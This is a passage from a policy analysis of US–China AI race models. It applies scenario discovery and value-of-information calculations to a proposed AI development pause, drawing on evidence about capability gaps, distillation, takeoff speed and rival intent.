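| Roussel and colleagues | Only the size of the lead | Part of the winner's advantage | Follows from payoffs |
| Aarne and Petrie | Part of the cheater's chance of winning | Left out | Follows from payoffs |
| Gan | Calculated from research and learning | Included, 18 months in the main case | Follows from chosen payoffs |
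| Delaney | Discussed in words | Discussed in words | Discussed in words, with rough probabilities |

Only Gan calculates how a lead changes over time. The models all include little about intent. A rival does whatever serves its interests, and both sides usually know what those interests are. Models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that each side knows how capable the other is.

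An analyst could represent doubt about the rival's intent by varying a number in the rival's payoffs, even if nobody can observe that number directly. In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether the rival races depends on how harmful it thinks a loss of control would be, and the leader may hold a different view. If $\Delta = 0.2$ and $W = 1$, a leader that puts the harm at 5 would pause, but a rival that puts it at 2 would race.

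### When a formula is enough

An analyst who has a short formula can work out its boundary directly, without thousands of runs. Suppose officials believe that being first in the RAND model is worth between 4 and 12 more than being second, and that $x$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. The left side of the inequality then lies between 0.4 and 3.6. If the catastrophe cost is above 3.6, the countries are certainly in a coordination game, and if it is below 0.4, they are certainly in a prisoner's dilemma. PRIM would only approximate this boundary with a staircase of boxes, because the inputs are multiplied together.

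Part of Gan's model also has an exact solution. If two countries are equally capable, the monitoring condition depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The formula implies that a one-year pause is supportable throughout only if a lead must be at least 11.8 months to be decisive. If monitoring cost half as much, the threshold would fall to 6.3 months. If it cost twice as much, the threshold would rise to 21.4 months, which is longer than the whole takeoff, so the pause could not last a year under these assumptions.

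PRIM is useful when a model has many inputs that interact in ways no short formula describes. The leader-and-follower version of Gan's model has more than a dozen inputs, including the rate of learning from the leader, the growth of computing power, the price of monitoring and the payoffs. When a supplement varies five of them one at a time, the growth of computing power and the price of monitoring matter most, while the length of takeoff has little effect on when the agreement fails.

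Such a test can miss failures that depend on a combination of inputs. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement cannot begin at the baseline price of monitoring. At half that price, the agreement needs only 3.4 months and can begin. Neither close competition nor the price of monitoring alone explains the failure. Scenario discovery could vary all the inputs together and look for conditions under which the agreement fails within, say, two years. Gan's model is fast enough to run in a web browser, so thousands of runs should be practical. It is probably the best published race model for a first attempt.

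Chance and repeated decisions are further reasons to run simulations. A more realistic model might include accidental breakthroughs, false alarms and inspections that miss a secret data centre. After each event, the countries might renew the pause, tighten it or abandon it. Gan's game covers only the decisions at one review date. If two countries review a pause every three months for three years and have three options each time, they can make more than half a million sequences of joint decisions, even before chance events are added. A computer could sample these sequences, and PRIM could summarise which ones end badly.

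### When the model is wrong

The main objection to scenario discovery is that if the model is wrong, the search will misidentify the conditions under which policies fail. This is a serious objection for AI competition, because published models disagree even about whether fear of catastrophe restrains a race.

In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, a sufficiently costly catastrophe makes mutual restraint possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, each country decides when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser equally. The cost therefore cancels out when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. A worse catastrophe does not slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which countries deploy even though they expect a loss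 from doing so.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the catastrophe cost also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival accelerates. Tan explains that the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The disagreement is partly about whether the rival intends to accelerate. It still matters for policy, because an official who relied on the RAND model might try to convince the rival that AI is dangerous, while one who relied on Tan's would turn to liability for unsafe deployment or to sharing the winner's gains.

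Small differences in structure can matter just as much. Roussel and colleagues assume that catastrophe depends only on how careful the winner was. In the RAND model, acceleration by either country endangers both, whoever wins. The table shows the effect of replacing Roussel and colleagues' assumption with RAND's in their model, with $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 15% risk of catastrophe whenever the rival races. The last two columns give the cost of catastrophe below which the rival races against a pausing leader.

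| Lead | Rival's chance of winning: pausing / racing | Only the winner's carelessness matters | Any racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta = 0$ | 50% / 82% | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| $\Delta = 0.2$ | 12% / 38% | 3.56 | 1.34 |
| $\Delta = 0.4$ | 2% / 8% | 4.09 | 0.31 |

In the original version, a larger lead always makes the rival harder to satisfy. In the second version, the lead has little effect at first, but a very large one makes the rival much easier to satisfy, because a rival that is far behind creates the full danger by racing and raises its chance of winning by only a few percentage points. The original version is more realistic if the danger comes mainly from the finished system, and the second if the danger already arises during development. Gan's model is closer to the second version because it includes danger on both sides during development.

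The usual reply to the objection is to search across several models. An analyst can treat the choice of model as another uncertain input, run the policy in each model and give PRIM the combined results. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the cost of catastrophe is spread evenly from 0 to 5, and half of the runs use each version of Roussel and colleagues' model. The rival races in both versions if the cost is below 1.34, in only one if it is between 1.34 and 3.56, and in neither if it is above 3.56.

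A box with the single condition $C < 3.56$ contains every failure, but 31% of its runs are false alarms. Limiting it to runs of the original version removes the false alarms and still captures 73% of the failures. If PRIM restricts the choice of model like this, officials need to settle how the danger arises before they can rely on the box. They have a better reason to act on a box without such a restriction, because its conditions hold in every version tested.

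Combining models that different researchers built is harder than switching one assumption, because their inputs do not match. For example, Roussel and colleagues measure a lead as an index, while Gan measures it in months. The analyst would have to translate the models into common inputs and choose a single definition of failure, such as the rival racing while the country pauses. Each translation adds an assumption that could be wrong. Adding every available model can also mislead, since a poor one can produce failures that would not occur in reality.

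Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share the same simplifications. All the games between states described here have two players, each a single decision-maker, so none can represent a pause that fails because a third country overtakes both sides or because a company ignores its own government.

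## Evidence on lead persistence, takeoff speed and rival intent

To run a race model thousands of times, analysts need a plausible range for each input. Several organisations measure the gap between American and Chinese AI models, and most of their results are within a few months of each other. Estimates of takeoff speed come mostly from opinions and scenarios. The evidence on rival intent is weakest, because nobody can observe how a government would respond to a pause that hasn't happened.

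### Measured gaps between countries

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Individual scores are quite uncertain. Qwen3-Max, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in September 2025, scored 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. That range runs from about the score of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released eight months earlier, to above the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released more than two months later.

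The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with much newer American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap in July. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In cyber tasks it matched an American model from February, a gap of four months.

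Other measures make the gap look almost negligible. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are, as some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show.

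| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting tools in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Building exploits for a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% |

The two models differ by 1.4 percentage points on the mathematics test, where both are close to the maximum, and by 36 points on PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on its questions. An analyst estimating the lead in months should therefore give little weight to a gap of 3%.

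The date of a measurement matters too. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest American models in a front-end coding test. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

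Two months later, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one global ranking as newer models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, had also found it well below the newest frontier models in cyber tasks.

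The measured gap between Chinese and American models is smallest on the day of a Chinese release and grows until the next Chinese advance. Suppose a new Chinese model matches an American one that is six months old, and the next Chinese advance takes another four months. Just before that advance, the best Chinese model matches an American one that is ten months old. Measuring only on release days would give a gap of six months, although the average over the four months is eight.

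### Open models and hidden models

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The seven-month gap between countries is a separate comparison, averaged since 2023, so the four-month figure does not update it.

The two gaps often involve the same models because most leading Chinese companies publish their best work openly, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes. But the open gap concerns how soon a third country or a criminal group could have a given capability, while the country gap concerns only one rival. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open gap could widen while the country gap stayed the same.

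Both figures leave out models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch AI dates models by their public release, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. Chinese companies seem to release theirs sooner. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure that is its author's personal estimate.

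Unreleased models can also make a safety policy seem to reduce the American lead more than it does. If American companies tested each new model for six more months before releasing it, the gap between released American and rival models would shrink at first, even though American research had not slowed.

### What would be left after a pause

A seven-month lead today does not mean that the United States could pause for seven months without losing it. Yet Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats the length of the lead as the limit in a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

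tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

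Distillation is happening on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The article puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at three to six months and quotes an estimate that it could almost double without distillation.

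ChinaTalk reports a more detailed calculation by IFP, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, to about 6.5 months.

If a pause stopped American progress completely and China kept advancing at the usual pace without copying, these figures imply that China would be $13-t$ months behind after $t$ months. The actual gap would also depend on how much China could still learn from American models that were no longer improving.

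| What copying is worth to China | Gap when the pause begins | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6.5 months, until China draws level | 6.5 months | 0.5 months | None |
| Half of the gap that would exist without it | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Nothing, because American companies had blocked it long before | 13 months | 7 months | 1 month |

The first two rows start from the same measured gap, but after six months the lead is almost gone in the first, while more than half of it remains in the second. Amodei's rule matches the first row. ChinaTalk argues that China benefits from following close behind and would gain less if there were fewer new models to follow, which is closer to the second row. No country has paused, so there is no direct evidence for either.

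Copying is hard to block in practice. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic estimates that its latest measures have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers outside the developers' control already provide access to American models through foreign proxies. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that export controls and the action against distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

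The 13-month figure is also uncertain because it depends on how one counts computing power. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so the calculation values each doubling at about 3.25 months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio of about seven would give a lead of about nine months. The two ratios differ partly because the first compares leading companies and the second compares countries.

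A rival that stole the weights of a paused system would match it that day, however long the lead had been. The theft would also erase the two months of the lead that outsiders cannot see. The rival would still need chips and skilled staff to build a better system. Ideas can also spread without theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release.

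### Takeoff speed

Public statements about takeoff differ on whether it has already begun or is even likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman as writing in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". The same article quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying that most people in the Trump administration considered a rapid intelligence explosion overblown and unlikely.

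Many forecasts that seem relevant are about when advanced AI will arrive, not how long takeoff will last. Anthropic expects transformative AI systems by 2028. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Someone could accept both dates and still expect takeoff to last either three months or ten years. The 18-month figure in Gan's model is for the length of takeoff, but it comes from a scenario.

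A simple calculation shows why reasonable people can disagree so widely. Suppose takeoff requires ten successive doublings in the quality of AI software. The first takes $d$ months, and each later one takes $f$ times as long as the one before. AI that gets better at research pushes $f$ down, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas pushes it up. All ten doublings take

$$d\,\frac{1-f^{10}}{1-f}$$

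months, or $10d$ if $f = 1$. The table uses an invented value of three months for $d$ and adds a rival that begins its own takeoff six months later.

| $f$ | Length of takeoff | Doublings the rival has completed when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months | 3 |
| 1 | 30 months | 8 |
| 1.2 | 78 months | 9 |

Modestly different values of $f$ change the length of takeoff sixfold, and with it the value of a six-month lead. If each doubling is faster than the last, the leader finishes takeoff when its rival is less than a third of the way through.

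Data on AI research today can narrow the range of $f$ only a little. One difficulty is that speeding up part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. A company could therefore report huge gains in coding while its research advanced less than twice as quickly as before.

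Model progress has sped up. The top ECI score rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 154 in November 2025, or 10 to 11 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a gain of about 20 points in a year. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from different editions of the index.

We would expect to see this early in a takeoff, but there are other explanations. Companies have learned to train models that reason at length before they answer, and they have far more computing power. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. An acceleration that came mainly from buying chips could end when money or electricity ran short.

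The faster pace also means that a lead can shrink in months while the difference in capability stays the same. The open models' average shortfall of 8 points amounted to four months in 2026, but it would have amounted to about nine at the average pace from 2023 to 2025.

### Rival intent

Governments say a lot about AI, but their statements are weak evidence of what they would do. In the foreword to his July 2025 AI policy, President Trump wrote that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the policy did not mention AGI, according to TIME. Chinese officials could have concluded that the United States was racing in AI generally, but not that it was racing to build AGI.

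The position also changed within little more than a year. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after Trump met President Xi Jinping. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement shows that both governments saw some benefit in talking. The different names may reflect different views of what AI will become, or just a preference for cautious wording. Neither government publicly committed to matching a pause, so the talks are weak evidence of how either would respond to one.

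Chinese officials have also warned about AI's threats to security and governance, The Korea Times reports. Such a warning is weak evidence that China would accept limits if a government planning to race would be almost as likely to issue it as one that wanted limits. For example, if an analyst starts with a 50% chance that China would accept limits, and the chance of a warning is 90% from a government that wants limits and 80% from one that plans to race, hearing the warning raises the analyst's estimate only to 53%.

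An action that would be costly for a racing government is more informative. If 50% of governments that wanted limits would let foreign inspectors into their data centres, but only 5% of those that planned to race, seeing them do so would raise the chance from 50% to 91%. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

Spending is harder to fake than a statement, but it is also ambiguous evidence of intent. Private investment in AI was \$285.9 billion in the United States and \$12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported in The Next Web, but China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. This fits a country that wants to use AI in factories more than it wants to reach AGI first, or one that would like to race but cannot buy enough advanced chips. The investment figures also leave out state funding, which might matter more in China.

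Chinese companies' behaviour is evidence for the opposite view. Firms that collect millions of messages from American models evidently want to be near the frontier. But a startup can want this in order to sell a better coding assistant, whatever its government thinks about AGI, and a government that did want AGI might leave most of the development to its companies.

American officials often assume that China would exploit any restraint. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned in 2025 that China would take advantage of unnecessary American regulation and win. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks many claims of a Chinese advantage mistake the ambitions in central policy documents for actual capabilities. Her evidence is mainly about China's capabilities, so it does not settle whether its leaders are trying to build AGI. This is still disputed, so an analyst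 should include both possibilities.

Even after a pause began, China's behaviour might not reveal its intentions. In the second row of the pause table, China makes three months of progress in the first six months, which is half its normal speed. American intelligence agencies might interpret this as partial cooperation, even though China would be racing as hard as it could and had slowed because it had less to copy.

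A rival's beliefs matter alongside its aims. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, right or wrong. A government with no wish to dominate might still attack if it feared its nuclear weapons were about to be made useless by its rival. The collection's editors also describe a disagreement about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster, more transparent race could reduce dangerous uncertainty about rivals, whereas Brundage thinks speed itself causes companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

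### Exercises with human players

Exercises let researchers watch people make choices that no government has yet faced. RAND's two-hour Infinite Potential exercises totalled more than 1,400 player-hours in a year, according to Girven, with about 13 players per session. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a \$200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims it already has and asks Washington for help. Over six sessions, players repeatedly wanted credible technical verification, ways to work with leading AI companies, quick threat analysis and the ability to act fast.

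China's intentions are scripted in that scenario, so the sessions are evidence of how Americans might react if China started a race, not evidence that it would start one. In the ten sessions on an AI-generated virus, Shenk and colleagues found that players' policy recommendations consistently depended on their judgements about a few issues, such as whether AI fundamentally changes the biological threat. This finding helps an analyst decide which uncertainties to include in a model.

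Intelligence Rising is a longer role-playing game about an AI race. TIME describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. In one turn, nobody spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model eventually wiped out humanity.

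Much of the outcome stems from the rules, which assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The game's creators admit it is a flawed tool for prediction, and its moderator said he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong. A model built to test policies could use the players' moves, such as the export ban, without adopting the game's odds of disaster.

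Even several sessions for each combination of conditions would be too few for a vulnerability map. If a policy failed in three of ten sessions, its true failure rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take almost 100 sessions for a single combination. With only three settings for each of the three unknowns, there would be 27 combinations, requiring about 2,600 sessions, or 50 years at RAND's pace. With the 52 sessions RAND has reported, PRIM's first cut would be based on two or three of them.

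### Ranges for a first map

The table gives ranges that an analyst could defend today. They are deliberately wide because a range that is too narrow can leave out conditions under which a policy fails, and the main drawback of extra width is more computing time.

| Input | Range | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best public American and Chinese models | 3 to 14 months | Epoch AI, CAISI, Hindustan Times | Varies with the tests and the date |
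| Extra American lead from unreleased models | 0 to 6 months | ChinaTalk's estimate of 2 | One writer's judgement |
| Gap if China could not copy | 6 to 14 months | ChinaTalk, Hindustan Times | Inferred from computing power and a few experiments |
| Speed of a racing rival during a pause, compared with normal | 0.5 to 1 | The pause calculation above | Nobody knows how copying would change |
| Length of takeoff | 3 months to 10 years, plus a case with no takeoff | Opinions, scenarios and the calculation above | Nobody has observed a takeoff |
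| Rival's response to a pause | Match, partly match, ignore or exploit | Statements, spending and exercises | No sound basis for probabilities |

How an analyst samples values from a range also matters, especially for takeoff. Leaving aside the case with no takeoff, if the analyst samples uniformly between 3 and 120 months, only 18% of runs fall below 24 months, the limit for a fast takeoff in the pause example. Sampling on a logarithmic scale, which gives as many runs between 3 and 6 months as between 60 and 120, raises that share to 56%. The algorithm then has about three times as many fast takeoffs to learn from, though neither percentage is a forecast.

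Several of these inputs are probably correlated, so drawing each one separately can create futures that make no sense. For example, the gap without copying cannot be smaller than the gap with it. If an analyst draws the two evenly and independently from the ranges in the table, 36% of runs break this rule. It would be better to draw today's gap and multiply it by a factor between 1 and 2 to get the gap without copying.

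The rival's speed is linked to the leader's in the same way. Hindustan Times compares Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If this is even partly right, a run in which American companies release nothing for a year should not give China new American models to copy during that year. The simulation should calculate the rival's speed from the leader's releases and the rival's own resources.

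The unseen part of the lead may also be largest when takeoff is fast, because a company whose AI greatly speeds up research has a strong reason to keep that AI to itself.

The rival's intent may also depend on the length of the lead, as it did for the opportunistic rival. Suppose a pause fails only if the lead is short, takeoff is fast and the rival exploits the pause, and each condition holds in half of runs. If the three conditions are independent, the pause fails in 12.5% of runs. If takeoff speed is still independent but the rival exploits the pause in 80% of runs with a short lead and 20% of runs with a long one, the pause fails in 20% of runs.

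Correlation has a larger effect on the failure rate within a box. Among runs with a short lead and a fast takeoff, 50% fail in the independent sample and 80% in the correlated one. A government that knew it was in that position would therefore judge the policy much riskier if it used the correlated sample.

Correlated samples can also lead PRIM to report a condition that has no effect. If failure depended only on takeoff speed and rival intent, a short lead would still be correlated with failure because it is correlated with exploitation. An analyst can reduce this risk by using independent draws to find the boundary, excluding impossible combinations, and then giving plausible combinations more weight when calculating density and coverage.

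## From a vulnerability map to priorities for intelligence

The widest of these ranges may not be the one most worth narrowing. If a government would pause whether takeoff lasts three months or ten years, it has no use for a better estimate. Information is worth gathering only if it could change the choice of policy and the expected improvement justifies the resources needed to get it.

The boxes in a vulnerability map describe the conditions under which a policy fails, so they provide a list of candidate questions for intelligence. The map alone cannot rank these questions, because the ranking also depends on what the alternative policies cost and how likely each answer is.

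### The value of a fact

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls when a government learns a fact before it decides. Let $\ell(p,x)$ be the loss from policy $p$ in future $x$. A government that learns nothing more can only choose the policy with the lowest expected loss,

$$\ell_0 = \min_p E[\ell(p,x)].$$

Perfect information would tell the government exactly which future it is in, so it could choose the best policy for that future. The value of perfect information is

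$$\ell_0 - E\left[\min_p \ell(p,x)\right].$$

Partial information reveals one input, $x_i$, and leaves the others uncertain. Its value is

$$\ell_0 - E_{x_i}\left[\min_p E[\ell(p,x) \mid x_i]\right].$$

Imperfect information is a report, $s$, that may be wrong. Its value has the same form, with $s$ in place of $x_i$. None of these values can be negative if the government can ignore what it learns and the rival does not react to the government having the information.

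### The values for a six-month pause

In the invented example, the pause fails if takeoff lasts less than 24 months and the lead, $L$, is smaller than the ground the rival gains, $6r$. Suppose officials consider all combinations of inputs equally likely, so they give the pause a 10% chance of failing. The loss is 100 if the pause fails and zero if it succeeds. Not pausing always leads to a loss of 15 because the country forgoes the safety work. The expected loss from pausing is 10, so pausing is initially the better choice.

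The value of each fact on its own is as follows.

- Takeoff length is worth 4.0. Takeoff is fast in 40% of cases, and the pause then fails a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 25. A government that knew takeoff would be fast would therefore not pause, and would lose 15. If it knew takeoff would be slow, it would pause and lose nothing. The expected loss falls from 10 to $0.4 \times 15 = 6$.
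- The lead is worth 3.9. If the government knows that the lead is $L$ months, and $L$ is below six, the expected loss from pausing is $40(1 - L/6)$. This is more than 15 when the lead is under 3.75 months, so the government pauses only above that. Its expected loss is then

$$\frac{1}{12}\left(3.75 \times 15 + \int_{3.75}^{6} 40\left(1-\frac{L}{6}\right)dL\right) \approx 6.1.$$

- Rival intent, measured by the rival's effort $r$, is worth 0.6. The expected loss from pausing is $20r$, which is more than 15 only if $r$ is above 0.75. The saving is

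$$\int_{0.75}^{1} (20r - 15)\,dr \approx 0.6.$$

Learning the rival's intent is worth so little because even if the government were certain that the rival would ignore the pause, the expected loss would rise only to 20. The government would then switch to a policy with an expected loss of 15, reducing its loss by at most 5, and in three-quarters of cases it would not switch.

Knowing reliably whether the lead is above or below 3.75 months would be worth as much to the government as knowing the exact figure, because both would lead it to the same choice. An agency could therefore spend less by asking the narrower question.

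Combinations of facts are harder to guess.

| Facts learned before the decision | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| Intent | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Takeoff | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Takeoff and intent | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Lead and intent | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Takeoff and lead | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| All three | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The lead and intent together are worth 6.25, although their separate values add up to only 4.5. A government that knows both can tell whether the rival would overtake it during the pause, but it can't tell from either fact alone. An agency that ranked facts one at a time would put intent last and might never collect it, but intent adds 2.3 once the agency knows the lead. Takeoff and the lead, by contrast, are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because knowing either one can help the government avoid many of the same failures.

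These values are also limits on what the government should pay. If one unit of loss stands for \$1 billion, the government should spend at most \$4 billion to learn the length of takeoff.

### When the alternative changes

The values depend on the cost of not pausing as much as on the cost of pausing. Suppose not pausing costs 8 instead of 15. The government would then initially plan not to pause, since pausing costs 10, and a fact would be useful if learning it led the government to pause instead.

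If the government learns that takeoff is slow, it pauses safely, and it loses 8 only in the 40% of cases with a fast takeoff. Its expected loss is 3.2, so knowing the takeoff length is worth 4.8. If it learns the lead, it pauses when the lead exceeds 4.8 months. This reduces the expected loss to 3.6, so knowing the lead is worth 4.4. If it learns the rival's effort, it pauses when $r$ is below 0.4. The expected loss is then 6.4, so knowing the effort is worth 1.6.

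All three values are higher than before because the two policies are closer in expected loss, so a fact can change the choice more easily. If the loss from not pausing were 30, learning only the length of takeoff would be worth nothing, because even a fast takeoff would raise the expected loss from pausing to only 25, and the government would still pause.

The loss from not pausing may also depend on the uncertain facts. A country that keeps racing through a fast takeoff has less time to notice that its system is unsafe. Suppose the loss from not pausing is 25 when takeoff is fast and about 8.3 when it is slow, so that the average is still 15. Pausing also leads to an average loss of 25 when takeoff is fast, so the government has no reason to switch, and the value of learning takeoff speed falls from 4.0 to zero. Takeoff speed still affects the outcome as much as before, but knowing it no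 longer helps the government choose between these two policies. This is another reason to map the failures of every serious alternative.

### Reports that may be wrong

Intelligence rarely removes all uncertainty. Suppose an agency reports whether takeoff will last less than 24 months and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Out of 100 such decisions, takeoff is fast in 40 and slow in 60. The agency correctly reports a fast takeoff in 32 of the 40 and wrongly reports one in 12 of the 60.

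A pause would fail in 8 of those 44 cases, or 18%. That is above 15%, so the government should follow the warning and not pause. It then loses $44 \times 15 = 660$ over those cases, instead of the 800 it would lose by pausing. Saving 140 over 100 decisions makes each report worth 1.4, about a third of the value of knowing for certain.

If the agency is right only 70% of the time, it warns of a fast takeoff in 46 cases, and the pause would fail in 7 of them. Following the warnings saves 10 over 100 decisions, so the report is worth 0.1. In general, a report that is right with probability $a$ is worth

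$$13a - 9$$

when $a$ is above about 69%, and nothing below that. A 65% accurate report would still be better than a guess, but the government would pause whatever it said. Spending money to raise accuracy from 55% to 65% would be a waste unless the agency expected to improve further.

The best evidence on takeoff may come from the leading country's own laboratories rather than from spying. That country is likely to automate its AI research first, so its laboratories could see whether each advance takes less time than the last. Its government could require them to report how much faster their research is going, which would probably cost far less than recruiting a source inside a foreign company. Early figures might mislead if they covered only coding, and the rival's takeoff could differ from the leader's if the rival has fewer chips.

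### Doing without agreed probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities, which scenario discovery was designed to avoid. If nobody can say how likely a fast takeoff is, an agency cannot justify assigning a value of 4.0 to learning about it.

The usual reply is to reverse the calculation and ask how likely failure would have to be for another policy to be better. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as asking what one would need to believe to reject option A and choose option B. For the pause, the break-even probability is the cost of not pausing divided by the cost of a failed pause:

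$$\frac{15}{100} = 15\%.$$

An official who thinks the chance of failure is 2% and one who thinks it is 12% can both support the pause without resolving their disagreement. Intelligence is useful to them only if it might raise either estimate above 15%.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* applies this approach to the Port of Los Angeles. It assigns probabilities to the factors that scientists understand well and runs the model over many values of the others. The analysts then find how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be to justify hardening the port, and compare that threshold with the weaker evidence about the less understood factors.

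For the pause, an analyst might treat the lead as the better-understood input and leave the other two open. If leads are still spread evenly from 0 to 12 months, and takeoff speed and effort are independent, the chance of failure is half the chance of a fast takeoff, $q$, multiplied by the rival's expected effort, $\bar r$. Pausing is the better choice if

$$q\,\bar r < 0.30.$$

An official who expects the rival to work at half speed should pause unless the chance of a fast takeoff is above 60%, but that threshold falls to 30% if the official expects full speed. Officials who expect half speed and start at 40% can then ask whether any available evidence could raise their estimate above 60%. A warning from an agency that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 73%, but one from an agency that is right 65% of the time would raise it only to 55%.

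RAND's terrorism insurance study shows how this can help. According to Lempert and colleagues, two of 17 uncertain inputs mattered most to whether the federal programme saved taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than \$40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later compensate. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would compensate none of the uninsured losses, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption would have reversed the conclusion. Legislators therefore only had to decide whether a future Congress was likely to leave uninsured losses entirely uncompensated, rather than forecast precisely what it would do.

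An analyst can also calculate the value of each fact under several sets of beliefs to see whether the ranking holds. The next table varies the chance of a fast takeoff and uses the original loss of 15 for not pausing.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Value of learning takeoff length | Value of learning the lead | Value of learning intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
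| 60% | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |

Officials with these different beliefs would disagree about whether to investigate takeoff or the lead first, but they would all put intent last.

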